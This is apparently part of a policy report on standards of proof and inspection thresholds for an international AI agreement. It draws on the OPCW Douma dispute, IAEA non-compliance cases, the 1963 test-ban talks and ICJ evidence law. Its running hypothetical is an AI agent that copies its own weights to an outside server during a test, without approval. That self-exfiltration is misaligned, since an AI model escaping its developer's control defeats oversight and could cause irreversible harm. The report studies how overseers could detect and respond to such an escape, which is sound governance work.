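### The dispute over Douma

The OPCW's most serious internal dispute concerns an attack on Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. Investigators had examined two cylinders at apartment buildings, one on a roof above a hole and the other on a bed. They first reached the site two weeks after the attack and never examined the bodies of the dead.

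Two inspectors disagreed, and leaked documents made their objections public from May 2019. Ian Henderson, who had assessed the cylinders, thought they had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. This would point to staging by insurgents, who controlled the town and had no aircraft. Brendan Whelan, who had helped draft the interim report, complained that an edited version misrepresented the evidence. Toxicologists consulted in June 2018 had thought the victims' rapid collapse and foaming at the mouth did not fit chlorine. Whelan also objected that the samples contained only trace amounts of some chlorinated chemicals, which could have come from sources other than chlorine gas.

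The OPCW replied in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks. Its director-general, Fernando Arias, said that Henderson had never belonged to the Fact-Finding Mission and had played a minor supporting role, which Henderson disputed. Arias added that Whelan had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis took place, and that both men had treated incomplete information as conclusive. The Mission had obtained analyses from outside engineering experts and considered the damage consistent with falling cylinders.

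The IIT's later investigation answers the inspectors' objections better than arguments about their status, which do not settle physical questions such as whether a cylinder fell through a roof. The OPCW (2023) reported that the team had used 70 samples, 66 witness statements, trajectory simulations and models of how the gas spread. The team concluded that at least one Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people whom it could name. The simulations are relevant to Henderson's objection, and the gas models to Whelan's, since chlorine at a very high concentration can kill much faster than it usually does.

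On the published evidence, the IIT's account is the more convincing. The OPCW's position would still have been stronger if the 2019 report had set out the objections and answered them. Because it didn't, many people first read the objections in leaked documents, without a reply. An AI inspectorate could let any investigator attach a signed dissent to a report, and could require the team leader to respond in the same document.

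### From a finding to a penalty

In July 2020, 29 of the Executive Council's 41 members voted for a decision on the Ltamenah findings, three opposed it and nine abstained, according to The Trench. The Convention requires the support of two thirds of all members, which is 28, so the decision passed with one vote to spare. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons, identify where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, and correct its earlier declarations. The OPCW records that Syria did none of this.

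In April 2021 the conference of member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend several of Syria's rights, including its right to vote, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. No member state had received this penalty before, according to Newsday. Syria's government never accepted the underlying findings, and when the IIT blamed it for another attack, it called the charge "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

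Syria was supposed to regain its rights once it met the Council's demands. In November 2025, after Assad's fall, the conference let the Council decide based on any progress made. As of May 2026, Syria had not completed any of the measures. On 9 July the Council restored its rights by consensus, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to DW. The decision was reasonable if the aim was to reward a new government's cooperation, and it left the findings about 2017 intact.

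### What a nuclear safeguards conclusion asserts

The OPCW set up the IIT to investigate particular attacks, whereas the IAEA reaches a conclusion every year about each state where it applies safeguards, its system of checks on nuclear material. Most states have agreed to declare all such material and let inspectors verify it. If inspectors find no indication of diversion, the IAEA concludes that the *declared* material remained in peaceful use. This leaves open whether the state has undeclared material.

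If a state has also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful use. To do so, it must find no indication that declared material was diverted and no indication of undeclared material or activities. More than 70 states have this conclusion. The Protocol dates from 1997 and was partly a response to the discovery that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while inspectors were checking its declared material.

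The IAEA sets numerical goals for declared material. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. Detection probability is the chance that inspectors would notice if such a quantity were missing. Planners often aim for 90% for the most sensitive material.

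Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 1 kg of plutonium each. A thief who wants a significant quantity has to empty eight of them. If inspectors measure 50 containers at random, each emptied container has about a 75% chance of escaping. The chance that all eight escape is

0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10

The inspectors therefore have about a 90% chance of finding at least one without measuring the other 150 containers. If the thief took a little from every container instead, the inspectors would need more precise measurements.

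Losses are harder to detect at a large plant where plutonium flows through pipes as a liquid. Suppose the plant handles 8,000 kg a year and the annual balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. To limit false alarms to 5%, inspectors would have to disregard any apparent shortfall below about 130 kg. They would have a 90% chance of detecting a real loss from that balance alone only if it reached about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and more frequent measurements.

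"No indication of diversion" is therefore evidence against diversion rather than proof that none took place. With a 90% detection probability and a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11, so it cuts the odds of diversion by a factor of about nine. Nobody can calculate such a figure for secret sites, because nobody knows how likely inspectors were to find them. The broader conclusion, which also covers secret sites, therefore depends more on judgement than the basic one.

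This kind of accounting does not transfer easily to AI because copying a model's weights, unlike removing plutonium from a store, leaves the original in place. An inspector who checked the developer's servers in the example case would find nothing missing. A closer equivalent would be monitoring how much data leaves the servers and where it goes.

### How the IAEA finds non-compliance

The IAEA's inspectors report to its 35-member Board of Governors, which decides whether a state is in non-compliance. A simple majority of the votes for and against is enough. Neither the IAEA's statute nor its standard safeguards agreement specifies how convincing the evidence must be. The agreement lets the Board report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material was diverted, so the Board can act without proof that any went to a weapon.

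North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples and measured americium, which builds up as plutonium ages. The results indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. US satellite images also showed two apparent waste sites that North Korea had not declared and refused to let inspectors visit. In April 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors found non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. The evidence showed that the declaration was wrong but not how much plutonium was missing.

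**Iran, 2005.** An opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in 2002. Inspectors then found particles of enriched uranium, and Iran admitted to undeclared experiments and imports. The Board had most of this evidence by November 2003 but delayed a finding while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. It found non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, after Iran had resumed work it had agreed to suspend. The date of the finding depended more on diplomacy than on the strength of the evidence.

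In 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria cleared the ruins, put up a new building and allowed inspectors to visit only once, in 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli missiles. The IAEA considered that unlikely. It also had images of the building before and after the attack, and information about its size, its supply of cooling water and Syria's purchases. In May 2011 it judged that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared.

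The Board found non-compliance the next month by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Its resolution referred to Syria's "undeclared construction of a nuclear reactor" as an established fact, dropping the inspectors' qualifier "very likely". The Board was entitled to decide that "very likely" was good enough, but it should have said so, because later readers of the resolution cannot tell that the inspectors had any doubt.

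**Iran, 2025.** Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites, and the IAEA did not consider Iran's explanations credible. In May 2025 it concluded that three sites had been part of a structured, undeclared programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June its Board found Iran non-compliant by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully on undeclared material. The Board did not accuse Iran of building a bomb, and days later the IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to make one.

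Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel had prepared its attack well beforehand, so the finding should not be treated as the cause. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Britain, France and Germany then used a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal to bring back UN sanctions, which returned in late September. Before the attacks Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, its highest level, which is more than ten significant quantities. By November inspectors had not been able to verify this material for five months, so the IAEA knew less about it than before the finding.

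All four findings depended heavily on failures to declare or to cooperate, which are easier to prove than an intention to build weapons. An AI agreement could require developers to report certain tests and keep their logs. State A might then be able to prove that a developer broke its duty to report, even if it never established what sent the files to the server.

Even with a rule on reporting, the Board can treat similar conduct differently. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium, some of it to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find the country non-compliant. South Korea had disclosed the experiments itself, and the quantities were far too small for a weapon. Those are good reasons for a milder response, but whether a state broke its agreement should not depend on how well it behaved afterwards.

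Voting rules also affect which findings are adopted. If the IAEA Board used the OPCW Council's rule, which requires two thirds of all members, a finding would need 24 votes. The North Korean finding would have passed, but the Syrian finding and both Iranian findings would have failed. States that want an AI body to act on evidence like that against Syria would therefore have to accept a lower voting threshold, and with it more findings that a large minority refuses to support.

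| | International courts | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Did the state break its obligations, or did the accused person commit the crime? | Did anyone use chemical weapons, and who? | Did declared material stay in peaceful use, and is there any sign of undeclared activity? |
| Standard | From "convincing" to "fully conclusive" at the International Court of Justice; beyond reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction | "Reasonable grounds" for the IIT; none specified for member states' votes | None specified; numerical detection goals for declared material |
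| Main evidence | Documents, witnesses and expert reports, mostly from the parties | Samples, munition fragments, interviews, images and flight data | Material accounts, measurements, cameras, seals, particle samples and satellite images |
| Who decides on a breach | Judges | Executive Council, by two thirds of all members, and the conference of member states | Board of Governors, by a simple majority of votes cast |
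| Possible consequence | Binding judgment and reparation, or imprisonment | Demands to correct the breach, loss of rights, referral to the UN | Demands to correct the breach, report to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions |

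## Setting the threshold by the cost of error

Neither the ICJ nor the IAEA's Board has a numerical threshold of certainty that a new AI body could adopt. One way for the body to set its own is to compare the harm from two possible errors: declaring a breach that did not happen (a false finding) and failing to declare one that did (a missed breach). The more harmful a false finding is relative to a missed breach, the surer the body should be before it declares a breach.

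### The formula

In 1968, the law professor John Kaplan turned this idea into a rule for criminal trials. As Koppl (2018) restates it, a court should convict only if the expected cost of acquitting exceeds the expected benefit. An expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

Let *p* be the probability that the breach happened, C_F the cost of a false finding and C_M the cost of a missed breach. If the body acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_F. If it does nothing, its expected cost is *p* × C_M. Acting is the better choice when

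*p* × C_M > (1 − *p*) × C_F

which rearranges to

*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

C_M includes only the harm that acting would have prevented. If the agent's copies have already spread too widely for anyone to contain, C_M is small, however much damage the copies do.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of a false finding and the cost of missing a real violation. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that multiplying both costs by the same number doesn't change the decision. This is a problem for the ICJ's practice of requiring more proof for graver charges, because a graver charge usually makes both mistakes worse. The practice makes sense if the cost of a false finding rises faster than the cost of a missed violation. That may be true of a genocide judgment delivered years after the killings, because the judgment can no longer save the victims but will damage the state's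 reputation for decades.

### Three responses to the same evidence

In the example case, State A might ask for an inspection of the developer's servers, for sanctions, or for the permanent deletion of the model. The costs below are invented to show how the threshold changes with the response.

| Response | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly not acting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the servers | 1 | 9 | 10% |
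| Impose sanctions | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Delete the model | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The forensic test described earlier left a 27% probability that the accusation was true. That is enough to justify an inspection, since the expected cost is 0.73 for inspecting and 2.43 for not inspecting, but it is not enough to justify sanctions. With a prior of 20%, the same test gave a probability of 82%, which would justify sanctions but not deletion. With a prior of 2%, State A would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 5 for an inspection, 49 for sanctions and 441 for deletion.

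The harm from not acting falls from 9 to 1, though the alleged breach is the same, because each figure covers only the harm that milder responses would not prevent. Once inspectors have sealed the model in a secure facility, deleting it prevents little further harm. If they could not seal it, deletion would prevent much more, and the threshold for deletion would be lower.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest an escalating series of responses to ambiguous evidence. An inspectorate would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site, then use more intrusive methods than it is normally allowed. In extreme cases, it could demand that computing clusters be switched off during the investigation. They also suggest partial penalties, to deter a state from committing one large violation through many ambiguous ones. Suppose a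 state faces five independent accusations, each 40% likely to be true. None reaches a 50% threshold for sanctions, but the probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Partial penalties would prevent the state from exploiting the threshold in this way, but they would sometimes punish an innocent state.

How reliable detection has to be depends on the response it would trigger, but designers of verification systems often leave that response for later. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, does not specify what should follow detection.

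### What belongs in each cost

A false finding harms the developer, which may lose customers and months of work. State B may retaliate by accusing State A's own developers, restricting trade or leaving the agreement. Other states will be slower to believe the inspectorate's next accusation, just as they were slower to believe the United States after it invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. Other developers may stop running tests that would reveal an escape, for fear that investigators will mistake a harmless result for a breach.

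The main consequence of a missed breach is the harm the agent goes on to do. Some of that harm may be irreversible, because nobody can remove a copy of the agent from a server they cannot find. Other developers may also conclude that they can break the rule safely. If the breach later becomes public, the inspectorate will lose credibility, and states will have little use for it.

An inspection does harm by exposing secrets, whether or not the accusation is true. Suppose a breach would do 10 units of harm that an inspection could prevent, and exposing the secrets would do 1 unit. If the accusation is false, inspecting does 1 unit of harm with no benefit. If it is true, inspecting prevents 10 units of harm and does 1, for a net benefit of 9. These are the figures in the first row of the table. The 10% threshold is the harm the inspection does divided by the harm it would prevent.

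A less revealing inspection therefore justifies a lower threshold. Baker and his co-authors propose tests that would show inspectors only whether the developer complied. If such a test halved the exposure, the threshold would fall to 5%. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that better analysis by AI helps inspectors detect violations but also infer secrets from the same data. States could therefore become less willing to admit an inspectorate that improves its analysis.

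Any figures for these costs will be rough. *Decision Theory Reasonable Doubt and Utility Erroneous Acquittals* reports that jurors' thresholds differ significantly depending on whether they are asked how certain they must be or asked to value the four possible outcomes of their vote. Members of an AI body could answer both questions before any case arises and discuss the discrepancy. A member who demands 95% certainty for sanctions implies that a false finding is 19 times as bad as a missed breach, and should be able to explain why.

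### When a missed breach could be catastrophic

The formula works poorly if an escaped agent could kill millions of people. If a missed breach is a million times worse than a false finding, the threshold falls to about one in a million. An anonymous post online would be enough to justify action. The developer could never clear itself, because no evidence could push the probability of an escape below one in a million. State A would hardly need an accusation, since the probability of an escape would already exceed the threshold for every developer with a capable model.

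Some responses are catastrophic too, which brings the threshold back up. Bombing a data centre in State B could start a war. If the war would be a quarter as bad as the escape that the bombing was meant to prevent, the threshold for bombing would be 25%. Sanctions and long suspensions are harder cases, because they seriously harm the accused but that harm looks trivial beside millions of deaths.

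If the harm is great enough to justify an inspection at almost any probability of a violation, the sensible policy is to inspect every developer routinely. The IAEA similarly inspects nuclear material in states that nobody suspects of wrongdoing. With routine inspections, nobody has to treat a rumour as evidence, and an inspection doesn't imply guilt.

### Keeping the finding separate from the response

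One reply to setting the threshold by the cost of error is to keep the standard for a finding fixed and vary only the response with the stakes. A doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis starts antibiotics before the test results arrive because waiting could be fatal, but she does not yet record the diagnosis as confirmed. Similarly, an AI oversight body could order an inspection at a 10% probability of breach while stating that it had not found a breach.

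Philosophers of science had a similar argument in the 1950s. Richard Rudner held that scientists cannot decide whether evidence is strong enough without judging how bad a mistake would be. He thought people rightly demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others, since the same hypothesis may guide many decisions in which errors have different consequences. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that stating a probability also means accepting a claim on limited evidence.

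Jeffrey's position better suits a finding that an AI red line was crossed. One government may use the finding to revise its export rules and another to justify sanctions, and no single standard could reflect the stakes of both. Rudner is right that investigators must decide when to stop checking the logs, and that they should check for longer when the stakes are higher. But the stakes affect how much evidence they gather, not what they should say it shows.

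Jason Stanley went further in 2005, arguing that whether a person *knows* something can depend on what is at stake for them, and that higher stakes make knowledge harder to gain. The prospect of a catastrophe would therefore make it harder to know that the developer is innocent, but no easier to know that it is guilty, so even this view does not support acting on rumours.

Others object to considering costs in the finding at all. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13*, notes for a philosophy of law course, raises the objection to Kaplan that jurors and judges should aim at the truth rather than the best consequences. A fixed standard largely meets this objection, because the body could no longer change its finding based on how it expects State B to react. The body would still need a reason for setting the standard where it does, and the costs of a mistaken public declaration are a reasonable place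 to start.

Separating the finding from the response protects the public record, but it does little to protect the accused developer, because State A could still impose ruinous sanctions on the basis of a rumour, without any finding. The separation also fails if the agreement makes sanctions automatic after a finding, because members who oppose the sanctions will then vote against the finding.

### How the threshold changes behaviour

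Kaplow asks how a threshold affects what people do before any accusation, whereas the formula takes the alleged breach as given. Lowering the threshold deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages more harmless ones, because people fear a mistaken finding. The best threshold depends on how many acts of each kind would change and how much each matters, so it could be far above or below 50%.

A threshold that rumours could meet would also weaken deterrence. Suppose the penalty is 100 units, and an ordinary standard leads to findings against 70% of developers that break the rule and 5% of those that obey it. Obeying then reduces a developer's expected penalty by 65 units. If a rumour is enough, the figures might be 95% and 90%, and obeying would reduce it by only 5 units, leaving developers little reason to pay for safeguards.

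Kaplow shows that demanding stronger evidence may also increase the number of false findings, because it weakens deterrence, which leads to more harmful acts and therefore more investigations. For example, if there were 20 escapes a year and the wrong developer was blamed for 10% of them, there would be two false findings a year. If a stricter standard halved that error rate but weakened deterrence enough that escapes rose to 100 a year, there would be five false findings.

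This reasoning can also support a low threshold, which Kaplow recommends where the harm is extreme and easily deterred and there is little useful activity to discourage. A state that deliberately releases a self-copying agent may fit that description, since few legitimate projects resemble such a release. The ICJ, however, would probably require its highest standard of proof for the same accusation. An accidental escape during a test fits less well, because penalties cannot deter every accident and a low threshold would discourage valuable safety testing.

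Kaplow also separates punishing past conduct from regulating future conduct, such as approving a drug. Decisions about the future resemble medical ones, so it makes sense to decide whether to order an inspection or pause by directly weighing the costs of error. Sanctions for a past breach call for his broader analysis, although he concedes that the necessary data are not readily available. He also notes a familiar argument that demanding strong evidence makes it harder for officials to pursue their political opponents. Rival states would be similarly tempted to use an AI agreement against each other.

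### Three inspections or seven

Experts can estimate how many breaches a system would miss, but governments must decide how many to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about this in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

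Both sides had changed their positions on the number of inspections before. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviets offered three in August 1960, when the Americans wanted 20, and withdrew the offer the next year, saying the West wanted to send "NATO spies". Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. President Kennedy replied that the United States had already lowered its request from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten. By February 1963 it was asking for seven.

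Daley is largely right that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, but the American figure also had a technical basis. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US arms control agency, explained it at a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963). New data had reduced his agency's estimate of relevant tremors in the Soviet Union from about 420 a year to about 170. Cutting 20 inspections in the same proportion gives eight, so better science accounts for most of the fall to seven, though it does not explain why 20 was the right number to begin with.

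Fisher said that 30 to 40 tremors in an average year were the most suspicious. Suppose there were 35, that five were secret tests, and that inspectors picked sites at random and always recognised a test. Seven inspections would have about a 70% chance of catching at least one test, and three about 38%. A seismologist could improve these figures but could not say whether a 38% chance was good enough.

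Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the same hearing that no system could be foolproof, so his test was whether any undetected cheating would be too small to change the military balance substantially. In terms of the formula, he wanted a treaty under which a missed breach would do little harm. He also suggested that Moscow saw inspections differently because Soviet officials could learn a good deal about an open society without them, while American inspectors would be entering a country that depended on secrecy. Moscow therefore gained less from inspections and had more to lose. A joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, attributed the gap to "two different lines of reasoning" (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

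Domestic politics made compromise harder. Senator J. William Fulbright complained at the hearing that Americans who wanted more inspections were seen as patriots and those who wanted fewer as "soft on communism". Even Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections were needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

Kennedy and Macmillan suggested a quota covering several years, so that inspectors could make more visits in a suspicious year and fewer in a quiet one. Press reports, such as *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* in Papers Past, put the quota at 30 inspections over seven years. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The American and British negotiators replied that they would accept, without inspections, a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, according to the State Department's *Editorial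 Note*. The treaty signed that summer banned tests in those three environments. Underground tests remained legal and became routine, as the National Security Archive notes.

The two governments also disagreed about what to settle first. Moscow wanted to fix the number of inspections and leave the details for later, while Rusk argued that even a hundred badly arranged inspections could provide no assurance. The value of a probability threshold also depends on such details. State A would gain little from a right to an inspection at 10% if State B could choose which servers the inspectors saw.

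## The burden of proof, refused access and destroyed records

The party that asserts a fact normally has to prove it, and in the example case that party is State A. Without this rule, anyone could force a company to disprove any accusation. But the rule works best when both sides can get at the evidence, and here the developer controls the logs, the staff and the original weights. If this evidence shows that the agent escaped, the developer has a strong reason to withhold it.

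When the accused refuses access or destroys records, courts rarely make it prove its innocence. They have milder ways to relax the usual rule on proof, and most of these leave the burden on the accuser.

### Who has to produce what

A party without the burden of proof may still be unwise to stay silent. Just Security noted that Myanmar had no legal burden to prove another explanation for the violence, but Myanmar still offered three, because silence would have made the judges' decision easier. The developer is in the same position with its explanation about a backup.

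State A has to show that no human approved the copying, and negative facts are harder for an accuser to prove. In *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), Guinea complained that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had arrested a Guinean businessman without telling him why. The ICJ did not make Guinea prove that nobody had told him. It reasoned that a public authority can usually show that it followed a procedure by producing the paperwork, and the Congolese government produced none. Similarly, State A can't search a whole company for a permission that may not exist, but a developer that gave permission could prove it with one email. An AI agreement could therefore require State A to prove the copying and the developer to prove the approval.

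The World Trade Organization (WTO) goes further and obliges governments to answer its dispute panels' requests for information. In *Canada–Aircraft* (1999), Canada argued that it owed the panel nothing until its accuser, Brazil, had made a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to win unless the other side effectively answers it. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, rejected this argument because a panel may need the information to judge whether the accuser has a prima facie case, and the accused is not entitled to make that judgement for itself.

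Matching weights alone would not make a prima facie case of self-copying. State A would have a reasonable one if the hosting company's records also showed that the upload came from the developer's test machines while the agent was running. The developer could answer it by naming the engineer who made the backup and producing a record of her login.

### Presumptions

A presumption reduces what the accuser must prove. Lawmakers choose a fact that is easy to prove, and courts treat it as proof of another fact that is harder to prove. If the presumption is rebuttable, the accused can still show that the second fact is false.

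Under a rebuttable presumption in the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. The amount of computing is fairly easy to establish because the provider knows how much it used. The consequence is also mild, because the provider takes on extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, without being accused of wrongdoing.

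*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stricter rules. Its draft treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

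Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. Even so, a developer that exceeded their limit could not defend itself by proving that its model was harmless. The draft in effect treats every unauthorised large training run as a step towards superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Inspectors would avoid long arguments about capability and intent, but some developers of harmless models would break the rule.

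Presumptions are riskier when the basic fact is the location of some files. Suppose an agreement presumed self-copying whenever a model's weights turned up outside its developer's control. A developer whose weights had been stolen would have to prove that the model had not copied itself. State A could steal the weights itself and put them on a server in its own territory. Drafters should choose a basic fact that the accuser cannot manufacture, such as the developer's failure to record a test it had a duty to record.

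### "Cannot rule out"

AI companies apply a similar presumption to their own models. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and in September it designated the model as Critical. Anthropic reasoned the same way in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before establishing that the model needed them.

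Under this standard, uncertainty counts against the model. Like the OECD post's demand for proof of safety before deployment, this works as a precaution but not as a standard for a finding of breach. The developer is best placed to run more tests, and it can relax the safeguards if the results are reassuring, but some doubt will nearly always remain. Say that 10% of models at a certain level have a dangerous capability, and that the available tests miss it 20% of the time but never raise a false alarm. If a model shows no sign of the capability, the probability that it has it anyway is

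(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 2%

A careful developer could truthfully say that it "cannot rule out" the capability whether it put the probability at 2% or 60%. State A should therefore not present the phrase as an admission that the capability exists. If tribunals began to treat it as one, developers would soon stop publishing their doubts.

### What control of the evidence allows

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. It blamed two Yugoslav warships acting with Albania's connivance, but its main witness had only seen mines being loaded at a Yugoslav port, and nobody had seen the ships lay them off Albania. As a fallback, Britain argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

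The International Court of Justice (1949) held that Albania's control of its waters did not prove that it knew about the mines and did not shift the burden of proof. But that control had prevented Britain from obtaining direct evidence, so the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

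In the Corfu Channel case, the judges inferred that Albania must have known about the mines. Albania had watched the channel closely for months, and its gunners had fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. The nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore. Experts estimated that the minelayers had spent between two and two and a half hours in the area, which gave the Albanian lookout posts plenty of time to notice them. When the British found the minefield, Albania protested about the minesweepers but not about the mines, and it never opened an investigation. The Court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

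Likewise, a developer's control of its servers would not prove that it knew what its agent was doing. But sending a terabyte of weights at one gigabit per second takes more than two hours. If the developer monitored all outgoing traffic, had a security team on duty throughout the transfer, and never investigated it, its claim that it didn't know would be hard to believe.

Britain had obtained some of its evidence by force. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes, cut 22 mines loose and took two to Malta for examination. Britain argued that it had to secure the evidence before someone removed it. The Court replied that only the most powerful states could use a right to intervene in this way. It ruled that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, but still relied on the mines as evidence. Similarly, if State A hacked the developer's servers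 to save the logs, it might break the law and still be allowed to use what it found.

### Three refusals

An adverse inference is a conclusion drawn against a party because it withheld or destroyed evidence that it controlled. The Corfu Channel judges declined to draw one against Britain. Albania argued that the British squadron had entered its waters as a show of force, not in the "innocent passage" that international law permits. The Court asked Britain for the squadron's orders, known as XCU. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The judges relied on what the ships had done. Their guns had been in the normal position, and nobody had opened fire even after two ships hit mines. By 14 votes to 2, the Court found the passage lawful.

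Britain has since released the orders. In *The Corfu Channel Case*, Carty (2004) used the government's files to show that British officials had worried less about security than about losing the case. In October 1948 the attorney general, Sir Hartley Shawcross, told the prime minister that Britain would probably lose its damages if it disclosed the orders. The Foreign Office's legal adviser wrote that the orders gave the impression, which he called "the truth", that the voyage was mainly a test of whether Albania would fire again, with a "plastering" to follow if it did.

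The judges could therefore have drawn a correct adverse inference that Britain expected the orders to damage its case. But they could not safely have gone further and inferred that the passage was unlawful, because they accepted that a voyage to test Albania's reaction could still be innocent. Carty suggests that Britain probably deceived the Court unnecessarily.

In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, Serbia had blacked out parts of the minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, a body set up in Belgrade in 1992, during the wars in Croatia and Bosnia. Bosnia asked the ICJ to order the release of the full text. Bosnia's representative recalled in *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*, an article from the Institute for War & Peace Reporting, that the Court refused because it considered that it already had enough evidence. The judges noted Bosnia's suggestion that they could draw their own conclusions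 from the gaps, but did not announce any.

The Court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh, argued in a dissent published with the judgment (International Court of Justice, 2007) that the Court should have required unedited copies and, if Serbia still refused, drawn inferences more freely. He was probably right. Serbia had already given the minutes to the tribunal that was trying its former president, Slobodan Milošević. According to a press report reproduced in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa*, lawyers at the tribunal said that Belgrade had openly asked for cuts to protect its case at the ICJ. Later in 2007, a book by one of Milošević's allies quoted some of the transcripts, and IWPR's *New Light Shed on Belgrade Role in Bosnian War* (2007) took them as a hint that the judges may have been wrong about Serbia. A few excerpts cannot establish that the judges were wrong,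 but they could have read the whole record if they had insisted on it.

In *Canada–Aircraft*, Brazil complained that a Canadian export agency had subsidised aircraft sales by lending on generous terms. The panel asked for the terms of one deal, and Canada refused to provide them. Canada objected that Brazil had not yet made a prima facie case and that the panel's confidentiality rules were inadequate, although Canada had drafted most of those rules.

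The WTO's Appellate Body rejected both excuses. It held that a panel may infer from such a refusal that the missing information would have hurt the party withholding it, and described this as ordinary reasoning from facts rather than a punishment. But the panel had declined to draw that inference because Brazil had not tried to show that the loan was cheaper than a commercial one. The Appellate Body said that it "might well have" decided differently in the panel's place, but it left the panel's decision in place. It also advised panels to warn governments during a case that a refusal may count against them.

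The judges in all three cases knew of a refusal, but none of them based a finding on it. The ICJ went further in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, drawing inferences more freely where Myanmar had controlled information, kept investigators out or failed to investigate events itself. Akin stresses that this neither lowered the standard of proof nor reversed the burden. The OPCW's investigators, by contrast, had drawn no inference from Syria's refusal to cooperate over Ltamenah.

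### When to draw an adverse inference

Together these cases suggest five conditions that an AI tribunal could apply before it counts a refusal against a developer:

1. The developer controls the evidence, and State A cannot get it elsewhere. The agent's command logs would qualify, but traffic records that the hosting company also holds would not.
2. The developer had a clear duty to keep or produce the evidence, either under the agreement or because a competent body ordered it to.
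3. The request was specific. If the developer won't reveal which account started the transfer, the answer is probably awkward. If it won't hand over "all records concerning the agent", it may simply be protecting years of unrelated work.
4. The developer has no adequate excuse and has turned down reasonable compromises, such as letting an independent expert read the logs at its offices.
5. The inference is consistent with the other evidence. If reliable records show that the files reached the server a week before the test began, no refusal can prove that the agent sent them during the test.

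The three refusals met these conditions to different degrees.

| | Britain's naval orders | Serbia's council minutes | Canada's loan terms |
|---|---|---|---|
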